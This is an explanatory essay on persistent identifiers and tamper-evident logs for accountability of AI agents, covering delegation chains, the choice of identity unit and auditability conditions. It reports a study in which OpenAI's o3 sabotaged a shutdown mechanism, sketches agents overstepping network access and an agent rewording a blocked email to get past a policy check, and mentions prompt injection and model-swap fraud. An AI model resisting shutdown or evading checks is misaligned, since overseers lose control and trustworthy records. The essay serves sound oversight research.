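# Persistent Identity and Tamper-Evident Records for Autonomous AI Systems

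## The problem of finding out which AI system did what

Persistent identity and tamper-evident records help establish what an autonomous AI system did and who should answer for it. A persistent identity is an identifier, such as a name, a number or a cryptographic key, that stays with the same system over time, along with a rule for what counts as the same system. A tamper-evident record is a log of the system's actions that lets later readers detect alterations but does not prevent them. Engineers, researchers and government bodies have taken up both ideas as AI systems began to make purchases, send emails and run code without a person approving each step.

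An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as calling software tools, spending money or sending messages, with little step-by-step human direction. Its decisions come from a model, the set of numerical weights that results from training. Many agents can run on one model at once, and each running use of the model, with its own context and task, is an instance. The developer (the "provider" in EU law) trains or builds the system. The operator (the "deployer") runs it for some purpose. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. One company can fill all three roles, for example by building and running an agent that works on the company's own accounts.

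### The wrong ticket

Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, describe a simple case that illustrates most of the problem. A user asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent. The booking is valid, but it is for a non-cancellable business-class ticket. The user wants a refund but cannot tell whether the user's own agent, the agency's or the airline's was at fault.

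Several different sequences of events could have led to that ticket. The user's agent may have turned "cheap" into a request for the next available seat. Or it may have passed on a price limit correctly, and the agency's agent may have dropped the limit while rewriting the request for the airline. The airline's agent may have received a clear request for the lowest fare and offered a business-class seat as if it were the lowest. Or the user's instruction may have been so vague that no agent departed from it.

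Ordinary logs help little here because each business sees only its own part of the transaction. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that financial systems typically log that an action was executed ("payment executed") without linking it to what the user wanted, who approved it, or how the authority to pay passed from one agent to the next. The airline could show that it received and filled an order, and the agency could show that it forwarded a request. Even if both records were accurate, they would not bring the user any closer to a refund. They omit what engineers call the delegation chain, the sequence of grants of authority that runs from a principal through agents and sub-agents to the final act.

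Naming the model would not help much either, since all three agents might run on the same commercial model. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes a related problem with OAuth, a widely used standard for giving one online service limited access to another on a user's behalf. People working with OAuth have not always distinguished a piece of software from a particular instance of it. The distinction matters more with agents, because one agent can create another to do part of a job. Kühlewind and Birkholz call the second agent a sub-agent, and they use the term to describe its position in a chain. The agency's agent is a sub-agent in the user's transaction and may be the lead agent in the next.

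It can also be unclear who an agent's principal is. The user is clearly the principal of the first agent. The airline's agent is handling the same request, but the airline runs it and may well earn more from a business-class seat. Kühlewind and Birkholz trace the chain of authority back to the user, which establishes where the request began but not whose interests the last agent in the chain was serving.

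### Accountability, auditability and auditing

The same difficulty arises when more is at stake than a wrong ticket. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, imagine a company's agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, then drafts and sends an email for an employee. A day later, the recipient complains that the email disclosed confidential information. The company has to find out what happened, whether the agent complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. Nian and colleagues argue that with most agent systems in use today, companies cannot answer these questions with confidence. The systems' logs often omit failed attempts, human approvals and handovers between agents, and few systems protect their logs against undetected changes.

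The same paper defines three related terms. Accountability is the goal, and it means that an auditor can determine whether a system complied with policy and assign responsibility for violations. Auditability is the property a system has when it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible. Nian and colleagues break this property down into five conditions. Auditing is the process of reconstructing the system's behaviour from the evidence, checking it against the policy and assigning responsibility.

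Nian and colleagues draw their main claim from these definitions, that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is close to a truism, since an auditor without trustworthy evidence cannot determine compliance. Its more useful implication is that anyone who wants accountability has to arrange for the evidence before anything goes wrong. An auditor who arrives after the harm can work only with the evidence that survives, and cannot add details that nobody captured or make an unprotected log trustworthy.

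Finding the responsible component is also only part of determining who must pay. Even if an audit established that the agency's agent dropped the price limit, contract and law would still determine whether the agency owes the user a refund. Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent, but says only that knowing which entities took part, what authority they had and what they did would "presumably help" someone decide who bears the consequences.

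Monitoring often uses the same data for a different purpose. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes it as watching AI systems for signs of risky behaviour and intervening before they cause harm. A monitor may examine a model's incoming requests, internal computations, intermediate reasoning or output. In the flight case, a monitor might have halted the purchase when the fare passed some limit. It might equally have allowed the purchase, because buying a business-class ticket is ordinary and looks wrong only when compared with the user's original request.

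Kühlewind and Birkholz confine their design to the other task, proving after the fact what happened. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents that work across company boundaries, separates the two tasks just as clearly. Four of its five layers block requests. The fifth, the accountability layer, only records each checked action so that an investigator can trace it later.

A checkpoint that inspects each tool call before it runs, and can block it, can also write a protected record of the call. Nian and colleagues regard this as the only stage at which a system can both observe a live action and create such evidence. They hold that audits are still necessary when a system can block actions. An action that passed the checkpoint can still turn out to be harmful, and if a human overrode a block, someone may need to know who did so.

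### A name and a record

The proposed solution is to give every agent a lasting identity and to record its consequential actions under that identity in a tamper-evident log. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of security for AI agents, requires that each agent sign every tool action with a private key belonging to its own unique identifier, and that the signed entries go into a data structure that exposes later changes. Only the holder of the private key can produce such a digital signature, but others can check it with a matching public key. The survey describes the result as a guarantee that nobody can alter the history afterwards. This is too strong, because people with access to the log can still change or destroy it, although the technique gives others a way to notice.

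The identity has to outlast the agent. Kühlewind and Birkholz observe that some agents exist only for one delegated sub-task, and an agent's records can long outlive the process that produced them. By the time the user reads the booking confirmation, the instance that placed the order may have shut down. The credentials an agent uses to prove its identity to other services are also normally short-lived, so an investigator needs a way to link an expired credential to a party who can still answer for the action. That identity can be thin, linking the action to a responsible human or organisation, or thick, identifying the agent itself as one lasting unit with coherent goals.

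Either part is weak without the other. Suppose that all three agents in the flight case carried verified names and that nobody kept a record. The user could list the participants and the companies behind them, and would still not know which of them turned a cheap fare into an expensive one. Now suppose that a complete and unaltered log existed, but without reliable names. The user could read that some agent removed the price limit a few seconds before the purchase, and every company could deny that the agent was its own. An entry in the log that *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* describes avoids this by holding both kinds of information together: the agent that made the request, the model that acted, the time, the tool, and a hash of the instructions to the tool. (A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, which changes if the data change.)

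Older research on computer networks describes more exactly what the combination achieves. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing groups of agents, builds on a system called PeerReview, in which every machine signs all its messages and records them in tamper-evident logs, which other machines audit as witnesses. The system guarantees that when witnesses detect a fault, they can link it irrefutably to a faulty machine, and that a machine that behaved correctly can always defend itself against a false accusation. The second guarantee gives honest businesses their own reason to want such records, because an agency whose agent passed on the price limit intact could prove it.

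However, PeerReview's guarantees concern departures from a protocol, which fixes in advance what each machine may send, and no protocol defines what counts as a cheap flight. *AUDITA* extends the second guarantee to "graded semantic responsibility", which roughly means degrees of blame for the content agents pass to one another. This is closer to the user's complaint, but it requires a kind of judgement that checking a protocol does not.

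Kühlewind and Birkholz write that an agent's record of its own actions can be useful but cannot by itself settle a dispute with an outsider. In their design, the user's side, the agents and the outside services each record their own part, and a shared identifier links the entries. An auditor could then compare the request the agency's agent reports sending with the one the airline's system reports receiving. The comparison fails if the airline refuses to record its part or if all the operators collude, and Kühlewind and Birkholz list both among the cases their architecture does not solve.

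### Who is asking for this

Bengio and colleagues wrote in the November 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report that when an agent does harm, investigators have to establish which system did it and who had authorised that system to act. The report's advisory panel includes representatives of 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. The update describes work on secure digital identities for agents, identifiers for particular instances, and systems in which users set explicit permissions and auditable logs show what the agents did. Bengio and colleagues wrote that these frameworks were at an early stage and that it was too soon to say whether they would be effective or practical at scale, given the likely costs, the difficulty of fitting them to existing systems, and the chance that people would tamper with them or find ways around them.

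In May 2026, Singapore brought together researchers, AI companies and government safety institutes for an international exchange on AI safety. The resulting guidance on agents contains ten principles and is not legally binding. The auditability principle is that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, while it runs and afterwards. Another principle, traceable identity, calls for unique, verifiable identifiers. Some legislators have gone further on records. The EU's AI Act, for example, already requires automatic logging for systems it classes as high-risk.

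Technical standards are less advanced. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, to hold a session on the subject. The IETF declined the request on 6 July but later included the session in its November meeting in San Francisco, where, according to Flanagan, the identification of agents was a recurring theme. The session's agenda included "Logging vs Auditing" and half an hour of open discussion on what a working group should cover. The architecture by Kühlewind and Birkholz is an individual draft with no official standing. Cloud companies such as Google and Alibaba already offer identity services for agents, but a common format for records that cross from one company to another has yet to be written. A year on, the caution of Bengio and colleagues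 still seems warranted.

Three questions about the proposal remain. The first is whether users could identify whose agent was at fault from a name and a record, even when one of the companies would prefer that nobody found out. The second is whether the law should require these measures, since they could work and still be too expensive or reveal too much about the people who use agents. The third concerns moral status, which a being has if it matters morally for its own sake. Giving an AI system a lasting identity and holding its past conduct against it can look like a step towards treating it as someone, and people disagree about whether a legislature could require both measures without first deciding whether AI systems have moral status.

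## Which unit counts as one AI system

An identifier can stay the same while the thing it names changes. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a fraud in which someone registers an agent under a valid cryptographic identifier, lets it earn a good reputation, and then secretly replaces the underlying model with a malicious one. Anyone who checks the identifier will find it genuine, although the reputation came from a model that no longer runs. An operator can also give an unchanged agent a new name every week, so that complaints never accumulate.

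A persistent identity includes a rule for deciding what counts as the same system, as well as a name. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) separates two questions that such a rule has to answer. Diachronic identity is about whether a system is still the same one after a change, such as an update. Synchronic identity is about whether two copies running at the same time are one system or two. For people, the body usually settles both questions, but an AI system has no body, and its operator can alter it overnight or copy it in seconds.

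### The candidate units

The weights are the easiest unit to identify exactly. A hash of the file stays valid until someone retrains the model, and an investigator could use it to trace the developer. But it can't be used to distinguish agents that share a model, as in the flight case. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, note that two deployments of the same weights share an identity at this level even if they behave differently. *The Pando Problem*, an essay on AI individuality, points out that the same weights could support both a polite assistant called Claude and a sneaky character it calls Fraud.

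A product version covers the weights and the software around them. It is what most people mean when they name an AI system, and developers usually publish test results for it. But one product can run on several models, and a version name covers every customer's use of the product. If one customer's agent misbehaves, the version name doesn't identify that customer.

An instance is a much narrower unit. The nearest equivalent in existing infrastructure is what Otsuka and colleagues call workload identity, in which each running process receives its own short-lived credential. These credentials can distinguish thousands of simultaneous copies of one agent. They let a service verify that a request comes from a trusted process, but not what instructions the process has or what it will do next.

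A conversation usually corresponds to one instance, but it can involve more than one. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a paper on how to count minds in language models, observes that a chat service may route parts of one conversation to a standard model and other parts to a reasoning model. An identifier for the conversation would keep the user's requests and the replies together, which is often what an investigator wants to read. But it would hide the change of model and leave out whatever the same agent did in other conversations.

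People who say "my agent" generally mean something longer-lived, made up of instructions, a persona, tools and a memory, and running on whichever model the operator has chosen. An identifier for this unit could follow an assistant for years. However, Otsuka and colleagues stress that all of these parts can change and that none belongs to one agent alone. An attacker can rewrite an agent's instructions by planting text for it to read (prompt injection), without changing its model or credentials.

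A group of agents can also be the natural unit if they worked together on a job that no member completed alone. An identifier for the group would track the joint result, but it would not show which member caused any damage. The group's membership may also change from one task to the next.

The last option is to treat the principal's account as the unit. The account leads to someone who can pay compensation or appear in court, but it cannot separate the principal's acts from an agent's, or one agent's acts from another's. Many organisations still rely on something similar. In a 2026 Gravitee survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared access keys, and only 21.9% treated agents as having their own identities.

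*This Is So Claude!* (2026), a paper on how people recognise an AI character, mentions two other possible units, the lineage (a family of models across versions) and the character itself. *The Artificial Self*, a paper on how AI systems form identities, argues that there are many coherent ways to draw the boundary. The technology doesn't determine which unit to use, so anyone who issues identifiers has to pick one that suits their purpose.

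### Identifiers for instances

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses the instance as its unit. It defines an instance by an initial user and a context window, which is the text a model can take into account at one time. In practice, this is roughly one chat session rather than a running process. If the user regenerates a reply, that creates a new instance, because the conversation can now continue in two directions.

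The unit is a single session because one session does not affect another unless they interact or change something they share, such as a bank account. Two sessions on the same system can also behave differently because their users gave different instructions or because an attacker hijacked one of them. An earlier malfunction in a session is therefore stronger evidence about what that session may do next than a malfunction in another user's session.

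In this proposal, an ID contains an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier is a unique string, which in its simplest form has one part shared by every instance of the system and one part unique to the instance. The attributes can be any information that would help someone decide how to deal with the instance. Chan and colleagues group them into behaviour (such as past incidents), properties (such as test results), context (such as the instructions and memory the instance is working from) and relationships (which instances created it, and which it created). Some attributes apply to one instance and others to every instance of the system. Similarly, an aircraft's tail number can be used to look up the maintenance history of one particular Boeing 747 and facts that hold for all 747s.

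Chan and colleagues illustrate what an ID adds with the example of an agent that uses many web services to make recommendations to its user. The agent malfunctions without the user noticing and starts to spam discussion forums and overload other sites. Each service can cancel the access token it issued to the agent or block the IP address that sent the requests, but the agent can still move on to a new service. A token identifies a user or device to the service that issued it, so two services cannot use their tokens to tell that they are dealing with the same agent. A user account doesn't solve the problem either, because it distinguishes one user's AI systems from another's but not two agents that belong to the same user. If the agent had presented an ID everywhere, its operator would have received all the complaints under one identifier and could have shut it down.

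The advantage is smaller in another of Chan and colleagues' examples, where an agent creates sub-agents to make scam phone calls. Police could follow the links from each sub-agent's ID to the original agent and its user. But they could also ask internet providers to trace the IP addresses, and Chan and colleagues concede that IDs might only save time.

An ID is of little use if it does not belong to the instance that presents it. Someone could alter an ID in transit, forge one in an operator's name, or attach a genuine one to a different instance. Digital signatures and related techniques can counter these attacks, but they cannot guarantee that the attributes in the ID are true. Chan and colleagues noted in April 2024 that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the published description of the system.

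The larger problem for persistent identity is that chat sessions are short. A user whose session has a bad record can open a new one, paste in the old conversation, and receive a new ID with no incidents and no link to the earlier one. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that operators could look for similarities between the inputs of a user's different sessions, but they think such an invasive measure may be appropriate only where the stakes are high.

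### Thin and thick identity

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), by two law professors and a philosopher, approaches the question through liability. It begins with a story set in 2030. A Claude app offers to speed up a user's home internet, and the user accepts. The Claude agent makes seventeen copies of itself. Some test the network, and others consult a service that runs on GPT-7. A cluster of small open-source Qwen agents probes the router and surveys nearby access points, while Alexa, which runs the user's home, coordinates with the rest. Twenty minutes later, Alexa announces that the connection can improve by 60%.

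Three months later, two FBI agents knock at the door. The home network has been using other people's access points, including a defence contractor's. The user asks Claude to investigate, and it turns out that the Qwen agents had consulted a crowd-sourced mapping service called MeshBoost, and that an AI identifying itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" had authorised one of the proposed routes. The Qwen agents no longer exist. Alexa, Claude and GPT all report that they stayed within the user's settings, and nobody claims build 3847.20b. Arbel and colleagues ask how many AI actors the story contains. The Claudes could be eighteen agents or one, and the little Qwens could be agents in their own right or appendages of the others.

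Thin identity works much like the banking rules that link a transaction to a customer. In the story, it would tell the FBI which person or organisation was behind build 3847.20b. The name points to Anthropic, which makes Claude, but Arbel and colleagues think a mistake or misuse by a user is more likely. They also expect people to resist such links. Fraudsters want to hide, and even careful users take on some risk of liability by running agents, so they would prefer that the agents not be traceable to them.

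Arbel and colleagues want thick identity, which picks out the agent itself, because they expect that the law will sometimes have to act on AI agents directly when no human was well placed to prevent the harm. An example is confiscating funds that an agent controls. Such a penalty works only if it falls on the agent whose behaviour it is supposed to change.

They illustrate the point with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin behaves badly, Anna gets the blame. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law has to treat the twins as two agents. But if each twin is satisfied as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's offences and hand over her savings before a court can seize them. The only effective response is then to punish both, as if they were a single agent.

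The twins' bodies are the same in both versions, and only their goals differ. Arbel and colleagues conclude that a scheme for identifying AI agents must follow the structure of the agents' goals. If all eighteen Claudes pursue one goal and don't care which of them survives, shutting down one of them is no penalty. If each cares only about its own task, shutting down the wrong one doesn't penalize the one responsible.

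This argument is convincing about where a penalty should fall, but it assumes that AI agents have goals stable enough to follow, and the evidence on that is mixed. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Palisade Research tested whether models would resist shutdown. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when told that "the machine" would be shut down instead of the model, and models that already resisted did so more when told that the machine held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models extend their concern for themselves to their copies. But the results are also consistent with the wording of the prompt changing what a model treats as itself. A *Literature Review* of *The Artificial Self* reports a similar finding, that changing how a model's identity is defined can alter its tendency towards harmful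 acts as much as changing its explicit goals. If so, an operator could change the unit that thick identity is meant to follow by editing a few lines of text.

Even stable goals would be hard to observe. Two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals, and researchers cannot yet read a model's goals from its weights. Arbel and colleagues therefore propose a legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation", instead of trying to discover the boundaries from outside. Its AI managers would have financial reasons to share control only with agents that shared their goals. They add that none of this depends on whether AI agents are conscious or matter morally.

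### Five hard cases

Copying, merging, updating, wiping or moving an agent complicates any rule for deciding whether it is still the same agent. In each case, at least three things may or may not carry over: responsibility (the duty to answer for what the agent did), reputation (the past record that others use to decide whether to trust it) and revocation (the withdrawal of its credentials or permissions). The answers in the table are judgements about what would serve each purpose, and some are open to dispute.

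| Case | Responsibility | Reputation | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent copied into seventeen | Stays with the principal who set them going | Shared for the model and instructions, separate for what each copy did | Reaches all copies if the fault is in what they share, one copy if an attacker hijacked only that one |
| Two agents merged | May fall on either principal or both | Warnings about either agent carry over, good records do not | Each principal can withdraw only the authority that he or she gave |
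| Weights updated overnight | Unchanged for earlier acts | Needs fresh tests, unless the earlier tests allowed for the change | An earlier ban lasts until someone shows that the update fixed the fault |
| Memory wiped | Unchanged | Carries over for faults in the model, not for faults in the memory | Can end if the memory was the cause |
| Memory moved to another company's model | Stays with the principal and operator, but a new developer answers for the model | The old model's test results do not carry over | A ban follows whichever part was at fault |

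The copied agent is the clearest example of how the answer depends on the purpose. Chan and colleagues would treat copies as separate instances and link each to its ancestor, which an investigator needs to learn which Claude approved the route through the contractor's network. In a vote or a system of user ratings, however, the seventeen copies should count as one. Otsuka and colleagues warn that one agent identity can inflate its numbers by running as hundreds of instances that all present the same credential.

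Chan and colleagues illustrate merging with software that has two users' instances debate a question and gives both users the result. They treat the merged instance as new, because the two users could keep using the originals alongside it, and they link its ID to both parents. The links are most useful for tracing problems that come from a parent. If one parent was easy to manipulate, an attacker may be able to manipulate the merged instance in the same way, even if the other parent has no recorded problems.

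Ferrario's main example of updating is an AI system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease changes the mix of patients, so the provider retrains the system overnight for about a month and adds new fairness constraints. The hospital's own engineers make further changes that the provider does not oversee. The provider insists the system is still the same, and its accuracy is stable. Many clinicians disagree and want a full reassessment. Twelve institutions in the country have bought licences for the system.

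The EU's AI Act covers such a case with its rule on "substantial modification", meaning a change to a system already on the market that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. A high-risk system changed in this way counts as a new system and needs a new assessment. A provider who planned for the retraining could therefore replace every weight and still have the same system in law, whereas an identifier made from a hash of the weights would have changed on the first night. The rule is meant for deciding when old test results have expired, and it suits that purpose. It would be a poor rule for liability, because treating the system as new after an update does not undo the harm it did to a patient the day before.

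Ferrario proposes a more exact test, under which two AI systems are the same if they have the same function, must meet the same requirements, and meet them to the same degree. Ferrario offers it partly because the Act has no test for when two stand-alone high-risk systems running at the same time count as one. Authorities who find a fault in one have to decide whether to withdraw the other as well. The test would also help buyers. In another of Ferrario's examples, a vendor sells two face-recognition systems to two airports and charges far more for one of them, and officials suspect that they are in substance the same product. But a traveller wrongly flagged by one of the systems would need to know which airport's system did it, and for that purpose they count as two systems, however alike they are.

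Wiping an agent's memory repairs the agent only if the fault was in the memory. If an attacker had planted an instruction there, the wipe removes the danger, and there is a good case for restoring the agent's access. If the fault was in the weights, the wipe leaves the danger in place and may destroy evidence of it. Either way, the principal should still answer for what the agent did before the wipe, because otherwise anyone could escape a claim by deleting a file.

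A user who moves an assistant's memory to another company's model will probably feel that the assistant is still the same one. *Where is the Mind?* describes a proposal by the philosopher David Chalmers that would support this view, in which an individual is a sequence of instances, each taking over the conversation from the one before. The paper argues against this proposal and treats a change of model as the start of a new individual. Whichever view is right, a bank that lets the assistant pay bills needs to know that the user still authorises the payments and, separately, whether anyone has tested the new model.

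It seems better, then, to record several units and the links between them than to pick one for every purpose. Ramil and colleagues propose something like this, tying an agent's identity to a hash of its model, a profile of its behaviour, a cryptographic key and a grant of authority from a human. A model swap would then show up as a mismatch. But an honest update would also produce a mismatch, so the scheme still needs a rule about which changes an agent can undergo and remain the same agent.

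### Whether a system follows its own rule

An operator may announce one rule for what counts as the same thing while its software applies another. *Operational Identity* (Case, 2026) describes a method for detecting this. The method starts from Case's companion paper, *Referential Regimes* (2026), in which the operator first declares what must stay fixed for a thing to remain the same, and then which kinds of change preserve its identity and which break it.

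The declaration sorts the operator's records into groups, each of which should refer to one thing. Two records belong in the same group if a chain of identity-preserving changes connects them. The software also groups the records by assigning identifiers and deciding which histories to join. The audit compares the two groupings. The system fails if the audit finds even one pair of records that refer to the same thing under the declared rule but that the software treats differently.

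Case gives the example of a monitoring station that is declared to be the same station as long as it stays at the same site. One record describes the station with its original sensor, and two later records describe it with new sensors. Under the declared rule, all three refer to one station. The software, however, derives the station's identifier from the sensor's serial number, so it treats them as three stations. Every record is accurate and no two contradict each other, so an ordinary consistency check would find nothing wrong. An operator of AI agents could make the same mistake by declaring that its booking agent stays the same when the model changes, while its software issues a new identifier for each model. If the model changed between March and April, complaints from March would no longer appear in the agent's April record.

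An auditor can find a mismatch without learning which rule the software follows. In another of Case's examples, a database holds three versions of a legal rule: the original, one with renumbered sections, and one with a reworded sentence. The operator declares that versions with the same content count as the same legal rule, but the software issues a new identifier after any edit. An auditor who looked only at the original and the renumbered version might conclude that the software tracks structure, and advise the operator to declare that instead. The mismatch would remain, because the reworded version has the original structure and still receives a new identifier.

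The audit can return pass, fail or indeterminate. Indeterminate means that the auditor could not obtain what was needed, perhaps because of trade secrets, and Case insists that nobody should read it as a pass. A pass can also stop being valid when new facts emerge. Suppose the software gives three identifiers to three records with no known connection. This is correct at first, but if someone later discovers that all three records describe one agent before and after permitted updates, the identifiers break the declared rule, even though neither the software nor the records have changed.

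Case has checked the method on small constructed examples but not on a record system in use. The method detects software that splits one thing into several, but it does not treat it as a fault when one component merges things that the declared rule keeps apart, because another part of the system may still distinguish them. The fraud that Ramil and colleagues describe is a merger, in which two different models share one identifier and one reputation. A secret swap would also be missing from the history of changes that the audit relies on.

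## What a record must show to settle responsibility

Stable names for the three agents would not get the user in the flight case a refund if nobody had written down the price limit. Nian and colleagues work out what a log has to contain by starting from the conclusion that an auditor must reach. They write an audit verdict as a list of five items:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

The letter s stands for the action under audit, and c for the context in which the agent took it. The finding, ν, is either "comply" or "violate" under a stated policy. The letter r stands for the component or chain of components responsible for the action, and σ for whatever protects the record against unnoticed changes. Each item requires a different kind of evidence, so Nian and colleagues set five conditions.

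### The five conditions

Action recoverability is the condition for s. The log must contain the actions that matter to the policy, such as tool calls, database queries, approvals and hand-overs to other agents, in enough detail for an auditor to reconstruct them. The model's internal states don't count as actions. Nian and colleagues use two measures. The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and record fidelity is the average share of the necessary details that the log preserves for those actions. If an agent queried a database ten times and the log has ten entries that omit the query and the result, coverage is perfect but fidelity is poor.

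Lifecycle coverage provides the context for an action. Suppose that before the company agent emailed confidential information, a policy check blocked its first draft, the agent reworded it and tried again, and an employee approved the second attempt. A log containing only the customer query and the sent email would be accurate, but an auditor could not tell from it whether the agent had worked normally or got around the check. The measures of coverage are the share of phases that the log captures and the amount of activity in the phases it misses, since a log that captures 90% of the phases might lack one step or a thousand. Nian and colleagues have not resolved whether a missing approval means that nobody approved the action or that the system failed to record the approval. They suggest that systems may need to mark the start and end of every phase.

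A log meets the policy checkability condition if a program could decide from the log alone whether the agent obeyed the policy. Nian and colleagues restrict the condition to structural rules, which a machine can check, such as a rule that an agent needs the user's approval before it uses a certain tool. "Spend no more than $250" is a structural rule, while "find something cheap" is not. They allow three results for each rule: comply, violate and undecidable. The main measure is the share of rules that an auditor can mark as either comply or violate.

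To attribute responsibility, an auditor must recover the whole chain, from the component that carried out the action back to the principal. In the flight case, the chain runs from the airline's agent through the agency's agent and the user's agent to the user. A log that names only the airline's agent recovers one link of four and doesn't count toward the main measure, which includes only complete chains. When several agents produce a result together, with no single line of delegation, the auditor must recover the part of the network that connects each agent's output to the actions it influenced.

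The other conditions depend on evidence integrity, because someone could otherwise edit a log until it appeared to satisfy them all. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of integrity, from logs that people can change without detection to signed logs that outsiders can verify independently. If an operator signs an old log, the signature protects it only from that day on and can't show whether anyone edited it earlier.

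An agent's run counts as auditable if it reaches a set threshold on each of seven measures. Nian and colleagues do not say what the thresholds should be, so the definition does not yet settle whether 95% coverage is enough for a booking agent or for one that handles medical records. They argue that five conditions are enough because the verdict has five parts to fill in, but acknowledge that they have no formal proof. The argument depends on the choice of verdict. A court awarding compensation also needs to know what loss the action caused, which the verdict does not include.

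### One missing field

From these definitions, Nian and colleagues derive a proposition about how logs fail. A structural rule is undecidable if a field needed to check it is missing from the record of every step of the agent's run whose recorded fields could help. The proof is short. The auditor can decide the rule only if the fields recovered from those steps together include every field needed, and the missing field is in none of them.

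They call this "not a deep result", but it has practical consequences. Suppose the agency's software sends airlines requests in a format with fields for route, date and passenger, but not for a price limit. Nobody could then check whether the agency's agent respects its customers' limits, for this booking or any other, even if the agency kept and signed millions of entries. Adding the field in advance would have taken almost no work.

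The proposition is too strict in one respect. Suppose a rule requires a purchase to have the user's approval and cost at most $250. If the log shows a price of $1,100, the agent broke the rule, even if the log has no field for approvals. The missing field matters when someone wants to prove compliance. It is also not enough for every field to appear somewhere in the log, because an agent might record the approval for one payment and omit it for the next. The proposition is therefore most useful to log designers, as a reason to write down the rules first and derive the fields from them.

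### Three studies of auditability

Nian and colleagues support their position with three studies, all of which rely on tools that they developed themselves.

One study used Agent Audit, which examines an agent's source code without running it, to look for weaknesses in six well-known open-source projects: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. The program produced 617 security findings, classed 269 of these (44%) as critical and put 134 in its highest confidence tier. Almost two thirds concerned tools that accept the model's input without checking it, which could let an attacker run commands or extract data.

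These findings are about security, and nobody measured whether the six projects' logs met the five conditions. Nian and colleagues argue that a system that does not check the input to its tools cannot produce trustworthy records of its actions. This seems too strong, because a checkpoint outside the agent could keep a complete record of its calls, including any an attacker induced, and an auditor would find that record very useful. The total of 617 findings may also be inflated. When Nian and colleagues ran a later version of the program on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, it produced 680 findings, and an automatic review classed 615 of them as likely false positives. Most of these concerned privileges that OpenClaw gives its extensions on purpose. Nian and colleagues report no such review of the 617. Several of the six projects are also research code, and companies that sell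 agents may keep better records than the public can see.

Another study measured how much checking and recording every action slows agents down. Its system, Aegis, intercepts each tool call before it runs, scans its content, applies the operator's policies, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a human reviewer. It also writes a signed record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to produce its output, so users would not notice the delay. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks the researchers had prepared and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

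The result is good evidence that keeping records doesn't slow agents enough to justify going without them, although the 8.3 milliseconds exclude the wait when a call goes to a human. It is weaker evidence that the checkpoint would block attacks, since real attackers would adapt to it. Aegis records which agent made a call and in which session, but not the full chain of delegation behind the call. In the flight case, it could prove that the airline's agent sold the ticket, but that is not in dispute.

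The remaining study examined what an auditor can do when the logs are gone. Its method, implicit execution tracing, uses a secret key to slightly alter the probabilities with which each agent chooses its words, leaving a faint statistical signature in the text. An auditor with a register of the keys can then work out which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed between 82% and 87% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. In a test with all agent identifiers removed, agent-level attribution was 21.5% to 24.5%, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods. Nian and colleagues do not explain the gap between these results, and the lower one would be far too weak to justify blaming a particular company.

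The method also works only if the operators have built it into their agents beforehand, and nobody has yet tested it against someone trying to remove the signal. It can identify who wrote a text, but it cannot check a policy or repair an altered record. It might show that the agency's agent wrote a sentence in the user's booking confirmation, but it could not recover a price limit that no surviving text mentions. Nian and colleagues have not yet audited a deployed system while measuring all five conditions together.

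### Tying an action to an agent and a person

Credentials can supply the part of the chain that Aegis leaves out. In the architecture that Kühlewind and Birkholz propose, each agent generates and keeps a private key, and its organisation issues a short-lived credential tied to that key. A copied credential is useless without the key, unlike the bearer tokens that many online services use, which let anyone who holds a copy act as the agent. Agents that sign their own records must also use a key tied to their own credential. If several agents share a key, as they do at many organisations, a signature could have come from any of them.

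A key identifies the agent, and an access token gives it authority to act. The sample token in the draft lets agent-42 write to a calendar until a stated time. It also contains a chain naming user-123 and agent-42, which shows the calendar service who is acting and for whom.

The draft is inconsistent about where these names belong. Its text puts the human user in the token's "subject" field, but the sample puts agent-42 there and names the user only in the chain. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe the field names as placeholders, so this may be a slip. A finished standard would still have to specify who belongs in the field, because two companies that read it differently would attribute the same purchase to different parties.

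Flanagan points out that a service can verify an agent's authority for an action without knowing who granted it. An airline could use a token to confirm that an agent may spend $250 without learning whose money it is, provided that an auditor could trace the token to the user if a dispute arose.

When an agent passes part of its task to a sub-agent, the sub-agent should receive only the authority it needs, and never more than the first agent had. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose recording each hand-over, including the permissions it covers and any limits on their use. They would also record each change in permissions, so that an auditor could reconstruct what an agent was allowed to do at any moment.

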